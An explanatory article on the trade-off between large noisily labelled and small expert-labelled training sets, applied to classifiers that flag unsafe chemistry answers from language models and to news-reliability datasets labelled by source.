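# Training classifiers on large noisy corpora or small clean hand-labelled sets, and what the choice means for detecting unsafe AI outputs

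## What are noisy and clean labels, and why must one choose between them?

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as a chatbot's answers into safe and unsafe. Most modern classifiers learn from examples that have already been given a category, called a label. Accurate labels usually cost more than inaccurate ones, so a developer often has to choose between a large set of examples with many wrong labels and a small set with few. Researchers have studied this trade-off for decades, and AI developers now face it when they build classifiers to detect unsafe outputs.

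Suppose a developer wants to flag dangerous chemistry advice in a language model's answers. The rule is that an answer is unsafe if it gives practical help with making an explosive or a poison. A chemist could read a few hundred answers and label each one by this rule. Alternatively, the developer could take an existing dataset of questions on dangerous topics, collect the model's answers and label them all "unsafe" with almost no work. Some of those answers will be refusals or safety warnings, so their labels will be wrong, but the developer will have tens of thousands of examples.

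### How a classifier learns from labels

For each answer, the classifier computes a score *s* between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the answer is unsafe. The usual training penalty, called cross-entropy, is −log *s* when the label is "unsafe" and −log(1 − *s*) when it is "safe", so the penalty is largest when a confident score contradicts the label. After each small batch of examples, the training program adjusts the classifier's weights slightly to lower the penalty. After training, the developer picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every answer that scores above it. Nothing in this procedure checks the labels, so if refusals are labelled "unsafe", training raises the scores of refusals.

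Training a classifier from scratch takes many labelled examples. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), which describes a system for producing training data without hand labelling, puts the number for deep learning at tens of thousands to millions. A pretrained language model needs fewer because it has already learned a great deal about language from unlabelled text. Fine-tuning continues its training on labelled examples of one task, and those examples need to teach only the new distinction. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which about 1,000 carefully selected examples were enough to fine-tune a model for a specialised task. A single chemist could realistically label a training set of that size, though each mistake would affect the classifier more than it would in a larger set.

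### Clean labels, noisy labels and two kinds of error

A clean label is one that a careful, competent judge gives to a single item and that the developer treats as correct. The chemist's verdicts are clean labels. Noisy labels are cheap to produce, but some share of them are wrong.

Random noise is error that does not depend on an item's content. If an assistant copying the chemist's verdicts into a spreadsheet hits the wrong key once in twenty rows, the errors fall on recipes and refusals alike. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) defines the simplest version, symmetric noise, as a fixed probability δ that any label flips. Systematic noise is error that recurs on recognisable kinds of item. A layperson who marks every answer full of long chemical names as unsafe will repeatedly mislabel ordinary coursework, and a classifier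 trained on those labels can learn the same mistake.

Label errors whose probability varies from item to item are called instance-dependent noise. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, give the example of a blurry X-ray, which is easier to misread than a sharp one. They contrast this kind of noise with class-dependent noise, where the error rate depends only on the true category, as when annotators mistake wolves for huskies about equally often whatever the photograph looks like.

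Real labelling errors tend to depend on the item being labelled. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a statistical test that ruled out item-independent noise in Clothing1M, a widely used collection of clothing photographs. The pattern of errors also affects training. Islam and colleagues produced wrong labels by degrading the inputs, for instance with blur, then tested two established methods for learning from noisy data, Co-Teaching and DivideMix. Both failed in ways that did not appear when fallible raters had produced a similar amount of noise. A developer who knows only that 20% of the labels are wrong therefore cannot tell how much the errors will harm the classifier.

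Zhu and colleagues write the relation between true and noisy labels as an equation. Let η be the probability that an item is truly positive (here, unsafe), ρ₊ the probability that a positive item receives a negative label, and ρ₋ the probability that a negative item receives a positive one. The probability that the noisy label is positive is then

η_noisy = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) η + ρ₋

The factor in brackets is the fraction of the signal that remains. If 10% of unsafe answers are labelled "safe" and 20% of safe answers are labelled "unsafe", the factor is 0.7. When the two error rates add to 1, the factor is zero and the labels carry no information about which answers are unsafe.

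The developer's free labels are an example of this. They are domain-level proxies, meaning that a whole source, topic or dataset gets one label, which is copied to every item in it. Within the dangerous-topics dataset, every unsafe answer gets the right label (ρ₊ = 0) and every safe answer gets the wrong one (ρ₋ = 1), so the factor is zero. Such labels can help a classifier tell chemistry from cooking, but not instructions for making an explosive from a refusal to give them.

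### Measuring classifiers and labels

Suppose the developer has trained a classifier and the chemist has checked 1,000 of the answers it scored. The counts below are invented.

| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all answers that are unsafe, is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. Precision, the share of flagged answers that are unsafe, is 30 of 60, or 50%. Recall, the share of unsafe answers that the classifier flags, is 30 of 40, or 75%. The classifier is right about 960 of the 1,000 answers, the same number as a program that never flags anything.

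Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how fine-tuning changes precision and recall. They collected 41,944 answers from seven open models, of which 3.66% were harmful, and fine-tuned five existing safety classifiers on part of them. The best was Meta's Llama Guard 3. Without fine-tuning, it had a precision of 0.17 and a recall of 0.45 when it read both prompt and answer. After fine-tuning, its precision was 0.75 and its recall was 0.88.

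Both measures change with the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive item above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the only scores in the example are "flagged" and "not flagged", and a tie counts as half, the AUROC is 0.86. If unsafe answers became ten times rarer, the AUROC would still be 0.86, but precision would fall to about 9%.

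Cohen's kappa measures how much two labellers agree beyond what chance would give. *Measuring agreement among several raters* gives the formula as κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the table, the classifier and the chemist agree on 96% of answers. Two labellers who called nearly everything safe would agree on about 90% by chance, so kappa is 0.58.

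Kappa can also help identify a bad source of labels. Mishra and colleagues compared each prompt's label in its original dataset, "malicious" or "benign", with a label on the answer itself. The two matched on 50.46% of items, but chance would have produced about 47%, because about half the prompts were "malicious" and nearly all the answers were safe. Kappa was therefore 0.06. At least 93% of the answers to "malicious" prompts were safe. Part of the mismatch arose because two of the four prompt sources used "malicious" to mean prompt injection (text meant to override a model's instructions) rather than harmful requests.

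### Where cheap labels come from

The easiest way to label an item is by its source, but how often that label is wrong depends on which model wrote the answers. In *SoSBench*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) put 500 hazardous chemistry requests to a range of models from 2025 and had an automated judge check the answers against a written policy. GPT-5 broke the policy on 12.2% of the requests and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B on 90.4%. If every answer were labelled "unsafe" because the request was hazardous, the label would be wrong for about nine in ten of GPT-5's answers and one in ten of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B's.

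"Safe" labels can fail in the same way. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audits a well-known dataset whose "harmless" part is meant to teach models to decline harmful requests. The auditors judged 43.7% of the conversations they annotated in that part to be harmful. The original annotators had only picked the less harmful of two responses, and sometimes both were harmful.

Rules are another source of noisy labels. Weak supervision means labelling data automatically with rules, source labels or other models. Its basic tool is the labelling function, a small program or rule that assigns a label to an item or abstains. An example from Ratner and colleagues looks for the word "causes" between a chemical's name and a disease's name, labels the pair true or false according to which name comes first, and abstains if the word is missing. For the chemistry classifier, one function might mark an answer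 "safe" if it opens with an apology and a refusal, and another might mark it "unsafe" if it combines the name of an explosive with a temperature and a quantity. The names could come from an official list of hazardous substances; matching items against an existing knowledge base is called distant supervision. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022) explains that labelling functions overlap and contradict one another, so a further model can combine their noisy votes into training labels, and that Snorkel estimates each function's accuracy without any clean labels, from how the functions agree and conflict.

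Crowd workers, people hired online for short tasks, at least look at each item. In the larger version of *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of questions and answers, they judged whether each answer was safe given its question. Each pair received 3.34 annotations on average, and the workers agreed 81.68% of the time. Results elsewhere have been much worse. For *MetaHarm* (Jo and Wojcieszak, 2025), trained annotators, crowd workers and the language model GPT-4-Turbo labelled the same 19,422 YouTube videos as harmful or harmless. Crowd workers earned $2 for a batch of 25 videos, or 8 cents a label, and took a median of 18 minutes per batch. Measured against the trained annotators, the majority vote of three crowd workers had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, while GPT-4-Turbo reached 0.70.

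Language models have become better labellers since then. Mishra and colleagues checked the labels of their judge model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on 1,050 answers. It agreed with one human annotator at a kappa of 0.83 and with the other at 0.67, while the two humans agreed with each other at 0.66. On everyday requests, a model's labels can therefore come close to a careful person's. To find out whether this holds for advanced chemistry, the developer would have to compare the model's labels with a chemist's.

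### Why expert labels cost more

The most obvious drawback of hand labelling is the time it takes. The trained annotators in *MetaHarm*, ten communication students, needed four months, even though most videos were labelled only once. For chemistry, the developer would need people who can tell whether a described reaction would work, and few can. Ratner and colleagues observed that category definitions often change during a project, so the labelling may also need repeating. A developer can edit a labelling function and rerun it in minutes, but a chemist has to reread the answers. Buying an existing dataset does not avoid this work, since *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that careful re-annotation changed the safe-or-harmful label of 27.5% of the prompts examined.

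Some of the material also harms the people who read it. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 content moderators at one company and found that 24.4% had moderate to severe psychological distress. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The survey cannot prove that the content caused the distress, but the pattern is consistent with that. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, describe nightmares, intrusive thoughts and guilt among people who deliberately provoke models into harmful outputs, and argue that employers owe them support. Instructions for a synthesis are less upsetting to read than violence or abuse, so this harm is a smaller concern for the chemistry classifier than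 for most others.

Experts also disagree, so whether a clean label is correct depends on the rule and on how someone interprets it. Settling disagreements takes more experts. Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to mental health questions with a shared scoring guide. Agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the qualities they rated. It was lowest for answers about suicide and self-harm. The psychiatrists differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on five-point scales, and the researchers used interviews to trace these gaps to different views of good care. Averaging the scores would produce a compromise that none of the psychiatrists held. A chemist who applies a narrow written rule probably has an easier task, but annotators still vary in strictness. Of the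 1,050 answers that Mishra and colleagues had two people check, one annotator marked 161 as harmful and the other 103.

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more labels and better ones, because better labels can cost far more. If a chemist charges $100 an hour and spends five minutes on each answer, a label costs a little over $8, about a hundred times what the crowd workers in *MetaHarm* received. A budget of $5,000 would buy 600 labels from the chemist or 62,500 from the crowd workers. Copying a topic label onto every answer would cost nothing.

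## How far can quantity make up for wrong labels?

A set of 62,500 crowd labels may be more useful than 600 from a chemist, depending on how often the crowd workers err and whether their errors follow a pattern. Collecting more labels can compensate for random errors, which tend to cancel out, but it makes a classifier learn systematic errors more reliably.

### The price of random errors

Write "unsafe" as +1 and "safe" as −1, and suppose that every label flips with the same probability *e*. For an answer whose true label is *y*, the average noisy label is

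(1 − *e*) · *y* + *e* · (−*y*) = (1 − 2*e*) · *y*

A flip rate of 20% therefore shrinks the average signal to 60% of its original size.

Now suppose the classifier has to learn whether some feature, such as a temperature in the text, makes an answer more likely to be unsafe. In effect, training averages the labels of the answers that have the feature. The average of *n* labels varies by chance by about 1/√*n*, and flips hardly change this, because a flipped label is still +1 or −1. With *n* clean labels, a signal of size μ is μ√*n* times as large as the chance variation. With *m* noisy labels, it is (1 − 2*e*)μ√*m* times as large. The two are equal when

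*m* = *n* / (1 − 2*e*)²

| Flip rate *e* | Signal that remains | Noisy labels needed per clean label | Break-even price of a noisy label, as a share of the clean price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 1.6 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.8 | 36% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 6.3 | 16% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 25 | 4% |

If a noisy label costs a tenth as much as a clean one, the two are equally good value at a flip rate *e* of about 0.34, where (1 − 2*e*)² = 0.1. In the chemistry example, a crowd label costs about a hundredth as much as the chemist's, so the break-even rate is about 0.45. With 30% of labels flipped, the 62,500 crowd labels would be as useful as 10,000 clean ones.

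Real crowd workers can do much worse than that. The three-person majority votes in *MetaHarm* had an AUROC of 0.52, so they kept only about 4% of the signal. The developer's $5,000 would buy about 20,800 such votes, which by the formula would be equivalent to about 33 clean labels. The chemist would supply 600 clean labels for the same money.

The formula assumes that the classes are balanced, that errors are equally likely in both and, most importantly, that the errors are random. If 4% of answers were unsafe and a tenth of all labels were flipped, nearly three quarters of the "unsafe" labels would be wrong. If the two classes have different error rates, the factor 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ from the previous section replaces 1 − 2*e*.

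Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved an early version of this result. In their model, a learner has to choose among *N* possible rules, and each label flips with probability η, which is below one half. A rule whose true error is *d* disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate η + *d*(1 − 2η). The correct rule has the lowest rate, η, so the learner should choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Noise shrinks the gap between the correct rule and one with error ε from ε to ε(1 − 2η), and the number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size. To find a rule with error below ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, it is enough to have

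*m* = 2 ln(2*N*/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples. The learner does not need to know the noise rate in advance, since the lowest disagreement rate among the rules is an estimate of it. But the theorem concerns how much information the labels contain. Angluin and Laird also showed that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable, even for simple kinds of rule.

*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025), which models the effect of data quality on language models, derives the same discount from the training penalty. If the flip rate η is known, a developer can replace the usual penalty with

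[(1 − η) · (penalty for the given label) − η · (penalty for the opposite label)] / (1 − 2η)

On average this equals the penalty the clean label would have given. Dividing by 1 − 2η also multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − 2η)², so *D* noisy labels are worth *D*(1 − 2η)² clean ones.

### Errors that more labels do not remove

Suppose instead that a labeller always mislabels one recognisable kind of item that makes up 5% of the data, for instance by marking as unsafe every refusal that names a poison. With enough of these labels, the classifier learns to make the same mistake, and its error rate stays at about 5%, its error floor, however many more labels it gets.

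Suppose that training on *n* clean labels gives an error rate of 1/√*n*, and that training on *n* of the flawed labels gives the same rate plus the floor. This curve is invented for illustration, and real ones differ from task to task.

| Number of labels | Error with clean labels | Error with the systematic mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 15% |
| 400 | 5% | 10% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 6% |
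| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 5.1% |

On these assumptions, 400 clean labels do at least as well as any number of flawed ones. With a floor of 10%, 100 clean labels would be enough, and with a floor of 1%, 10,000 would be needed. If the task were harder and the clean error were 2/√*n*, each of these numbers would be four times as large.

A systematic mistake can create a floor on the classifier's error without affecting every item of a kind. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of item, *a* and *b*, both truly positive. Kind *a* makes up 10% of the data and has the wrong label 60% of the time. Kind *b* makes up the other 90% and has the wrong label 48% of the time. The correct rule calls everything positive and disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that calls *a* negative disagrees with 47.2%, so a learner that looks for the best fit will choose it, and more data will make that choice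 more certain. Most labels therefore have to be right on each kind of item the classifier can recognise, not just overall. If labellers err on 30% of refusals, more labels can compensate, but if they err on 60%, the classifier will learn that refusals are unsafe.

Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2005), in *Learning from Data of Variable Quality*, asked which data to use when a developer has several piles with different labelling error rates. Their method sorts the piles from cleanest to noisiest, calculates a bound on the classifier's error as each pile is added, and stops where the bound is lowest. One simulation with random errors used twelve piles, ranging from 20 examples with almost no errors to 5,000 examples with half the labels wrong. The method stopped after the eighth pile, where a tenth of the labels were wrong. This discarded about three quarters of the data and gave an actual error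 of 1.8%, the lowest of any cut-off. Very noisy data can do harm in this set-up because the learner gives every example the same weight, whichever pile it came from.

Crammer and colleagues also give a bound for labels that come from a slightly wrong rule, much like those from a labeller with consistent misconceptions. The bound adds two terms to the error of the best available classifier. One shrinks as the number of examples grows. The other is twice the average disagreement between the labellers' rules and the true one, weighted by how many examples each labeller supplied, and more data from the same labellers does not reduce it. This is a worst-case bound, so it does not prove that every such dataset has an error floor, but it does not guarantee that more data will make up for the wrong labels.

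Combining many noisy labels with some clean ones can reduce the number of clean labels needed. Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020), in *Strength from Weakness*, analysed a two-stage method. First, a network learns from *m* noisy or otherwise weak labels to summarise each item as a set of features. Then a second, usually smaller model learns from *n* clean labels, using both the item and its features. With clean labels alone, the error above the best achievable level typically falls as 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Robinson and colleagues proved that with the two-stage method it can fall almost as fast as 1/*n*, so halving it takes about twice as many clean labels. This requires the number of weak labels to grow at least as fast as *n*², so a developer who doubles the clean labels needs at least four times as many weak ones.

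The proof assumes that features useful for predicting the weak labels are also useful for the true task. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, Robinson and colleagues took weak labels from a network that was 90% accurate and whose mistakes depended on the image. With clean labels alone, the error fell as *n* to the power −0.46, close to the 1/√*n* assumed in the table. When they added the weak labels, the exponent was −0.97. It was −0.81 when the weak labels instead had random errors at a similar rate, so mistakes that depended on the image did not stop the weak labels from helping. Topic labels may not meet the proof's assumption, because they do not separate recipes from refusals.

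### Learning from mostly wrong labels

Researchers first tested these ideas at scale on images, where they could start from clean labels and add known amounts of error. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added randomly labelled examples to a fixed set of clean ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 random labels for every clean one. At that maximum, about 11% of the labels were correct, compared with 10% for pure guessing, but a convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, still identified 91% of the test digits. On CIFAR-10, a larger network reached 85% with ten random labels per clean one.

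These results depended on having enough clean labels. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. The inverse-square rule fits these numbers well. Random labels carry no signal, so the remaining signal is 1/11 in the first case and 1/51 in the second. The rule therefore predicts that the total number of labels must grow by a factor of (51/11)², or about 21. The total actually grew from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of about 23.

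Rolnick and colleagues attribute the robustness to averaging over batches of examples during training. Random wrong labels push the network's weights in different directions and largely cancel out, while correct labels push in a consistent direction. Larger batches made training more robust to noise, which fits this explanation. Skewing the errors towards particular wrong digits, with 20 noisy labels per clean one, made little difference until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. Clean labels still always gave better results than the same number of noisy ones. In all these experiments, the errors depended at most on the true category and never on the individual image, so the experiments did not test the kind of mistake that produces a floor on error within a category.

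Reddy, Cutler and Gehrke (2019), in *Supervised Classifiers for Audio Impairments with Noisy Labels*, tested how human and random labelling errors affect classifiers that recognise faults in voice calls, such as background noise or low volume. They created 5,000 clips with known faults and asked crowd workers to label them, and 34% of the labels were wrong. Their best classifier was 99% accurate after training on clean labels and 91% accurate after training on the same number of crowd labels. It reached 93% with half the labels randomised and 89% with 80% randomised, but it had four and five times as many training examples respectively, so the comparison with the crowd labels is not exact.

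Many of the crowd workers made the same error, marking clips with background noise or low volume as faultless, and the classifier trained on their labels confused the same categories. It misclassified 17% of the faultless clips, mostly as noisy or quiet, but less than 1% of the clips with background noise.

### Why networks fit correct labels first

A large network can memorise its whole training set, including the wrong labels, but it usually learns the general pattern first. Correctly labelled handwritten sevens look alike, so a training step that improves the network's answer on one tends to improve its answers on the others. A seven randomly labelled "two" has little in common with other mislabelled digits, so the network can fit it only by memorising that image.

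Yilmaz and Heckel (2020), in *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators*, describe this with an approximation that holds for very wide networks. After *t* training steps, the remaining error on the training labels is roughly

Σᵢ (1 − *h*λᵢ)²ᵗ *c*ᵢ²

Here *h* is the step size, and each *i* stands for one pattern of labels across the training set. *c*ᵢ measures how much of the labelling follows that pattern, and λᵢ measures how easily the network can produce it. If *h* is 0.1, then after 20 steps a pattern with λ = 1 has 1.5% of its error left, while a pattern with λ = 0.01 still has 96%. Correct labels mostly follow patterns with large λ, much more than wrong labels do.

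*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measures the two phases in small networks. After five epochs (passes through the training data), the networks gave the true answer for 96% of the mislabelled items when 20% of labels were corrupted, and for 83% when 80% were corrupted. Accuracy on new items peaked between the third and sixth epochs. The networks began memorising the wrong labels around the tenth epoch and had memorised at least 96% of them by the 200th.

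Early stopping uses this delay. The developer checks the classifier on held-out examples during training and keeps the version that does best. These examples can have noisy labels too, if the noise is random. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, show that with two classes and flip rate *e*, the error measured on noisy labels equals (1 − 2*e*) times the true error, plus *e*, so the version with the lowest measured error also has the lowest true error. On MNIST with random noise, a standard network scored 88% when Toner and Storkey stopped it this way and 34% when they let training run to the end.

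Toner and Storkey prove that this guarantee holds only for uniform random noise. Noisy held-out labels still worked about as well as clean ones in 93% of their experiments, including many where some labelling mistakes were more common than others. But the method failed when the most common label for a kind of item was wrong. The noisy held-out set then contains the same systematic mistake as the training set, so a classifier that has learned the mistake scores better than one that hasn't. Developers therefore need some clean test labels to detect an error floor.

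Networks usually learn the correct labels before they memorise the wrong ones, but recent work has found exceptions. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks trained on arithmetic problems memorised the wrong answers faster than they learned the correct ones. Training used the entire dataset at every step, where a wrong label could affect the weights more than a correct one. Most developers train on small batches, so the finding may not apply to them, but it shows that stopping training early does not always prevent a network from memorising wrong labels.

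Memorising wrong labels is also not always harmful. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models learned tasks such as four-digit addition from data in which some answers were wrong. They first learned to add and then memorised the wrong answers. By the end they reproduced nearly all the wrong answers they had seen and still solved nearly all new problems correctly. But the boundary between safe and unsafe answers is less clear than the rule for addition, which is exact and which a model can learn completely.

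### Labels from the web

Yilmaz and Heckel used early stopping to train on labels that nobody had checked. They chose 100 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for each category's keywords. The searches returned 1.45 million images, with 10% to 50% of the labels correct, depending on the category. A standard network trained on these images had an error rate of 10.56%, compared with 15% when trained on ImageNet's 130,000 clean images for those categories.

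The Flickr images probably did better because they included more correct labels in total. Even if only 10% of the labels in every category had been right, 145,000 would have been correct. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Yilmaz and Heckel replaced part of the clean training set with noisily labelled images. Accuracy fell when they replaced each clean image with one noisy image, and rose when they replaced each with ten.

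The approach worked less well when categories had overlapping keywords. Yilmaz and Heckel added 35 categories, some close to existing ones, such as "ice lolly" and "ice cream". A search for either term returned pictures of both, and the network mostly classified ice lollies as ice cream. It still did better than the network trained on clean data in most categories, but it made so many errors in the overlapping ones that its overall accuracy was lower. These errors are systematic, so collecting more search results would not have removed them.

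Wrong labels from web searches did much less damage than random ones in a Google study, *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2019). The researchers collected 212,588 images from web searches and paid for about 800,000 human judgements on whether the labels were right. They then replaced between 0% and 80% of the images in two clean datasets with wrongly labelled web images, and compared the results with those from randomly changed labels. *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels* (Jiang and Yang, 2020) gives the example of a dataset of car models with 60% of its labels wrong, where accuracy was 66% with web errors and 9% with random ones.

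Early stopping helped less with web errors than with random ones. Accuracy peaked and then dropped sharply as the network memorised random errors, but with web errors the drop was much smaller, and close to zero on the car dataset. Jiang and colleagues suggest that networks may not learn the correct pattern first when the wrong examples are realistic.

Pretraining reduced the harm from both kinds of error. On the car dataset with randomly changed labels, networks trained from scratch averaged 54% accuracy across the ten noise levels, and networks first trained on ImageNet averaged 70%. With web errors, the averages were 78% and 82%. This is encouraging for safety classifiers because most start from a pretrained language model, although pretraining does not identify which labels are wrong.

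Label errors like those in web image data may do more harm in safety classifiers. Jiang and colleagues think web errors are relatively mild because the mislabelled images resemble correctly labelled ones. Many of the mislabelled images also show things outside the dataset's categories, such as a fly labelled "ladybug". Learning to call flies ladybugs doesn't lower a network's score on a test that contains no flies. But a safety classifier will constantly receive refusals and warnings like those mislabelled as unsafe in its training data, and each one it flags is a false alarm.

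## What does a classifier learn when labels describe whole sources?

A classifier trained on source labels may learn to recognise the sources instead of judging the items. If every article is given its website's rating, or every answer to a dangerous question is labelled "unsafe", the classifier can predict the label just by recognising the website or the question. Researchers have studied this problem closely in news, where rating a website takes far less work than checking all its articles.

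### How one rating becomes thousands of labels

Media Bias/Fact Check is a website whose volunteers rate news publishers, scoring each one's factual reporting from 0 to 5. *SciLander* (Gruppi, Smeros and colleagues, 2022) describes how these ratings become labels. Publishers that score above 2 count as reliable, and those that score 2 or less, or that spread conspiracy theories, count as unreliable. To label articles for training, a developer gives each article its publisher's class, which is a domain-level proxy for the article's own reliability.

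Labelling whole sources produces very large datasets. NELA, a series of news collections that researchers often label this way, has 136,000 articles in its 2017 version, 713,000 in 2018 and 1.12 million in 2019. The 2020 version has 1.78 million articles from 519 publishers, or about 3,400 per publisher.

Many labels copied from a source to its articles are wrong. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the *Daily Mail*, which was rated "low" for factual reporting. In September 2018 the paper reported that Roy Moore, a failed Senate candidate, was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million. The article was accurate and closely matched the BBC's coverage that day, but it was labelled "unreliable".

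The number of labels also overstates how much information they contain. The formulas in the previous section assume that each label's error is independent of the others, but a single rating determines thousands of copied labels. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in clusters. If *N* labels come from sources with *m* items each, and errors within a source have a correlation of *r*, the labels are worth about

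*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. For 1.78 million articles and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 5,200 labels. If the correlation is 1, it is 519, the number of publishers.

### Recognising the site instead of judging the article

Zhou and colleagues tested what classifiers learn from source-level labels, using the 2018 version of NELA with equal numbers of "reliable" and "unreliable" articles. Their strongest classifier was RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, which they fine-tuned on titles and article text. They also trained a logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up a weight for each word in the title.

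The usual way to test a classifier is with a random split, which puts some articles from each site in the training set and others in the test set. RoBERTa's accuracy on a random split was 96.94%. Zhou and colleagues then used a source-disjoint split, which puts all of a site's articles in either the training set or the test set. Over five such splits, RoBERTa's accuracy averaged 80.36%, with a standard deviation of 11.91 points. It was above 90% on the best split and below 60% on the worst, compared with 50% for guessing.

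In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested whether recognising sites could explain the high score on the random split. They shuffled the ratings among the sites, so that a site's label no longer reflected its reliability. RoBERTa still scored 95.04%, although it could predict a new article's label only by identifying the site and using the label it had learned for that site.

| Classifier and input | Random split | Random split, shuffled ratings | Sites absent from training (standard deviation) |
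|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, title | 77.45% | 66.29% | 67.18% (4.13) |
| RoBERTa, title | 85.22% | 74.37% | 70.40% (4.28) |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.94% | 95.04% | 80.36% (11.91) |

The shuffled ratings show that recognising sites is enough to score about 95%. RoBERTa may have learned more than that from the real ratings, and its 80% on unseen sites suggests that some of what it learned applies more widely. But even the 80% measures agreement with the site's rating, so a classifier that correctly called the *Daily Mail* report reliable would be marked wrong.

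Results on unseen sites varied so much partly because some sites resemble those in the training set. For the ten test sites that RoBERTa classified best, Zhou and colleagues found that the nearest training site with the opposite label was on average 11.59 times as far away as the nearest one with the same label. For the ten it classified worst, the average was 5.79 times. This evidence is a little circular, because the distances came from RoBERTa's own representation of the articles, which should place correctly classified sites close to others with the same label. Still, Zhou and colleagues expect accuracy in practice to be towards the lower end of the range, because a new unreliable site may look unlike the old ones.

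### Checking for shortcuts

A developer can look for this problem before training a large model. Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with a simple word-count classifier, because its weights show which words predict the label. On FakeNewsNet, a dataset of celebrity and political news with a label for each article, such a classifier was about 78% accurate using only titles, while BERT, a pretrained language model, was only 81% accurate using the full articles. The strongest predictors of "unreliable" were mainly celebrities' names, because the fact-checkers who supplied the labels had mostly examined celebrity gossip. If a large model is barely more accurate than word counts, and the predictive words have little to do with reliability, the dataset probably contains a shortcut.

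Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, applied several such checks to a popular dataset of about 45,000 "real" and "fake" articles. All the real articles came from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones came from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. The word "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of real articles and 0.04% of fake ones. The two classes also had different topic tags, so a classifier given only the tag made no mistakes.

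Verma deleted the obvious clues (the tags, the agency's name and duplicate articles), but a word-count classifier's F1 score fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. The score was still 0.93 after he also deleted the 1,000 most informative words. Reuters' house style affects the whole article, so deleting specific words will not hide where a text came from.

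A more capable model relied more heavily on the shortcut. When the test articles covered different topics from the training articles, the word-count classifier's average precision (precision averaged over all thresholds) fell by 5.2 points. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model that had been nearly perfect on familiar topics, lost 12.9 points. Verma also tested the classifiers on LIAR, a collection of short political claims that fact-checkers had judged one by one. AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.57, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The change from news articles to short claims may explain part of the drop.

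### Does a wider range of sources help?

A classifier can easily recognise publishers when there are few of them. To make this harder, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, built a dataset of 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, removed duplicates and masked text in which publishers named themselves. The classifier's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, was 0.48 for publishers in the training data and 0.37 for unseen ones. When the training data contained only the most prolific publisher of each type, the score fell by about 0.5 on unseen publishers instead of 0.1, even though the classifier still had hundreds of thousands of training articles. Adding publishers can therefore matter more than adding articles when labels describe whole sources.

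Verhoeven and colleagues also trained the same model to name each article's publisher. It usually failed, with an average F1 of 0.04 across publishers, so recognising publishers cannot fully explain how it predicted reliability. This result is compatible with RoBERTa's 95% on shuffled ratings, because naming one of 488 publishers is harder than memorising which of two labels a site had. They also kept most of their model's weights fixed, so it had less capacity to memorise publishers.

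With fewer shortcuts, the classifier was much less accurate overall, scoring only 0.46 on a random split and missing many of the unreliable articles. It did worst when the training data lacked an entire kind of publisher. After training on left-leaning and centrist publishers, it scored 0.19 on right-leaning ones. Training on many publishers doesn't help much if they all differ from the new ones in the same way.

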